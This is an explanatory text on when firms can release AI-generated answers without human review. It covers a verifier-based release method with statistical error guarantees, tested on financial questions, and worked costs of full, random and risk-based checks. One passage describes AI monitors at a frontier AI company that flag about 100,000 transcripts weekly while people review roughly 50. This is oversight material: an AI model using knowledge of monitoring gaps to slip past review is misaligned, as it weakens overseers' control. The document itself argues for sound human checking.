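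A firm can review some answers and release the rest without review. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a method for releasing the answers most likely to be right. It applies to systems in which one model writes an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and suggests improvements. The first model can then try again.

A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and the number of attempts allowed. For example, a rule might release the first answer to score 0.95 within four attempts, and send the question to a person if none does. The firm chooses a rule as follows:

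1. It sets the highest error rate it will accept among released answers and how confident it wants to be. Cho and Sun used 5 percent and 90 percent.
2. It runs the system on pilot questions from its normal work. For each question, it picks one of the possible pass marks at random, and an expert grades the first answer that reaches it.
3. For each rule, it calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were 5 percent.
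4. It tests all the rules together, so that the chance of approving even one rule with an error rate of 5 percent or more is at most 10 percent.
5. It chooses the approved rule that releases the largest share of answers. If it can't approve any rule, every question goes to a person.
6. It then keeps the rule and both models unchanged, and people handle whatever the rule doesn't release.

The fourth step is necessary because when many bad rules are tested, one may look good by luck. Cho and Sun compared 30 rules, with three pass marks and up to ten attempts. If a rule's true error rate were 5 percent, the chance of seeing no more than one error in 100 graded answers would be 3.7 percent. That result might be convincing for a single rule chosen in advance. With 30 rules, one that allows all ten attempts is certain of approval only if the chance of seeing so few errors at a 5 percent error rate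 is about 1.1 percent or less, which 88 correct answers in a row would achieve.

Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, keeping 1,000 for the final test. They repeated the pilot 30 times for each number of expert gradings:

| Expert gradings | Average share of answers released | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
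| 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |

The average rose mainly because more of the pilots approved any rule. With 1,000 gradings, 27 of the 30 pilots approved none and released nothing. With 5,000 gradings, 29 pilots chose the same rule, which required the verifier's top score within ten attempts. It released answers to 250 of the 1,000 test questions, and three of those answers were wrong. Since every pilot used the same test questions, the steady 1.20 percent error rate mostly reflects the same three errors and is weaker evidence than it appears in the table.

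The expert gradings were still valuable because the verifier's scores alone were a poor guide. Cho and Sun also tried releasing an answer after three or five high scores in a row. With a pass mark of 0.90 or 0.95, this released 77 to 87 percent of answers, but 5.7 to 8.2 percent of them were wrong. Requiring a perfect score each time released at most 1.3 percent of answers.

Approving a rule takes far more gradings when its true error rate is close to the limit. In a simulation with a 10 percent limit, 600 gradings were usually enough for a system with an error rate 5 percentage points below the limit, but 16,300 were needed for a system 1 point below. On a set of harder financial questions, 800 gradings were too few to approve any rule at the 5 percent limit, although only 1.48 percent of the answers released under the strictest rule were wrong.

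The grades in this study came from the benchmark's answer key, which Cho and Sun corrected with help from an AI tool. No experts graded answers live. Real experts disagree and miss errors, and the guarantee doesn't allow for that. Unless experts would have reviewed the pilot answers anyway, the effort of reviewing them also takes a long time to recover. A rule that releases a quarter of the answers saves 5,000 reviews only after 20,000 more questions.

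A limit of 5 percent would be much too high for the market report. If each escaped defect takes 590 minutes longer to deal with than one found in time, an error rate of 1.2 percent adds an average of seven minutes per answer. At that rate, a three-minute review would still save time if it caught at least 43 percent of the errors. The firm should therefore base the limit on how much time an escaped error adds.

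### Full checks, random samples and samples by risk

Suppose the firm's reports contain 1,000 copied figures a month. Of these, 200 come from scanned tables, where 5 percent are wrong, and 800 from spreadsheets, where 0.5 percent are wrong. That makes 14 errors. A check takes three minutes and catches 70 percent of the errors it covers, and each error that gets through loses the firm 590 minutes.

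| Plan | Figures checked | Errors that escape | Total minutes, including escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 14.0 | 8,260 |
| Random fifth of all figures | 200 | 12.0 | 7,704 |
| All figures from scans | 200 | 7.0 | 4,730 |
| All from scans, random 5% from spreadsheets | 240 | 6.9 | 4,767 |
| All figures | 1,000 | 4.2 | 5,478 |

Checking every figure lets through the fewest errors, but the remaining errors are the kind the checker tends to overlook. Checking a random fifth of the figures catches very few errors, because four-fifths of them are in figures that nobody checks. Checking the scans instead takes the same effort and catches more than three times as many.

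A sample chosen only by risk can't reveal errors in the group the firm considers safe. If a new model starts misreading spreadsheets, nobody will notice until a client complains. In this example, also checking a random 5 percent of the spreadsheet figures adds a net 37 minutes of work a month. Over a year, the firm would check 480 of them and expect to find one or two errors. If it found ten, it would know that the group was no longer safe.

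Risk also depends on the consequences of an error. The market size belongs in the group the firm always checks, even if it comes from a spreadsheet, because the client may base an investment on it.

### What should bring a check back

The firm should restore a dropped check as soon as it changes the model, the instructions or the type of source, or starts using the drafts for a more important purpose, because the earlier clean drafts came from a different system or had lower stakes. It should continue full checking until the new arrangement has its own record of clean drafts.

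Some changes are harder to see, such as an unannounced update by a supplier. The firm therefore needs to keep auditing a random sample and decide in advance how many defects are too many. For example, it might audit 50 drafts a month, investigate the cause of any defect, and restore the full check if it finds two in the same month. If the true error rate were 0.85 percent, the firm would restore the check unnecessarily in about 7 percent of months. If the rate jumped to 5 percent, the firm would have a 72 percent chance of restoring the check in the first month. If it rose to only 2 percent, that chance would be 26 percent, so a small deterioration could last for months.

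The firm should restore the check immediately if a serious defect reaches a client, even if it is the only one that year. When the firm drops the check, it should write down the triggers for restoring it and name somebody to act on them. Otherwise, once the person who used to do the check has moved on to other work, nobody will be responsible for noticing that it is needed again. Anyone who resumes the check after a long break should first try it on a few planted errors.

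### Large volumes and rare, severe errors

The main argument against checking everything is that people can't keep up. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and people review about 50 of them. At ten minutes each, reviewing every flagged transcript would take more than 400 full-time staff. The monitors flag only one or two of every thousand transcripts.

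At that scale, sampling is unavoidable, but it gives little protection against rare, severe errors. Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains an error that takes 100,000 minutes to fix. That averages ten minutes of repair per draft, so a three-minute check that reliably finds the error is worth doing on every draft. Yet a firm that audited 352 drafts would have a 97 percent chance of seeing no such error. It would need nearly 100,000 clean drafts to show that the error was rare enough to drop the check.

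The second argument is stronger for severe errors. Being unable to check a payment or a prescription doesn't make it safe to send, and a firm with too many to check can hold some back or produce fewer. Volume is also a weaker excuse in much professional work than at an AI company. The lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm*, for example, had several days to check 27 citations.

The volume argument works better where errors do little harm. In the market report, checking page numbers saves time only if more than 6.7 percent of them are wrong. Finding no errors in 44 page numbers is enough to show that the rate is lower, and two reports contain more than 44, so the firm can soon start checking only a sample. It should keep checking the market size in every report, however long it has gone without finding an error there.
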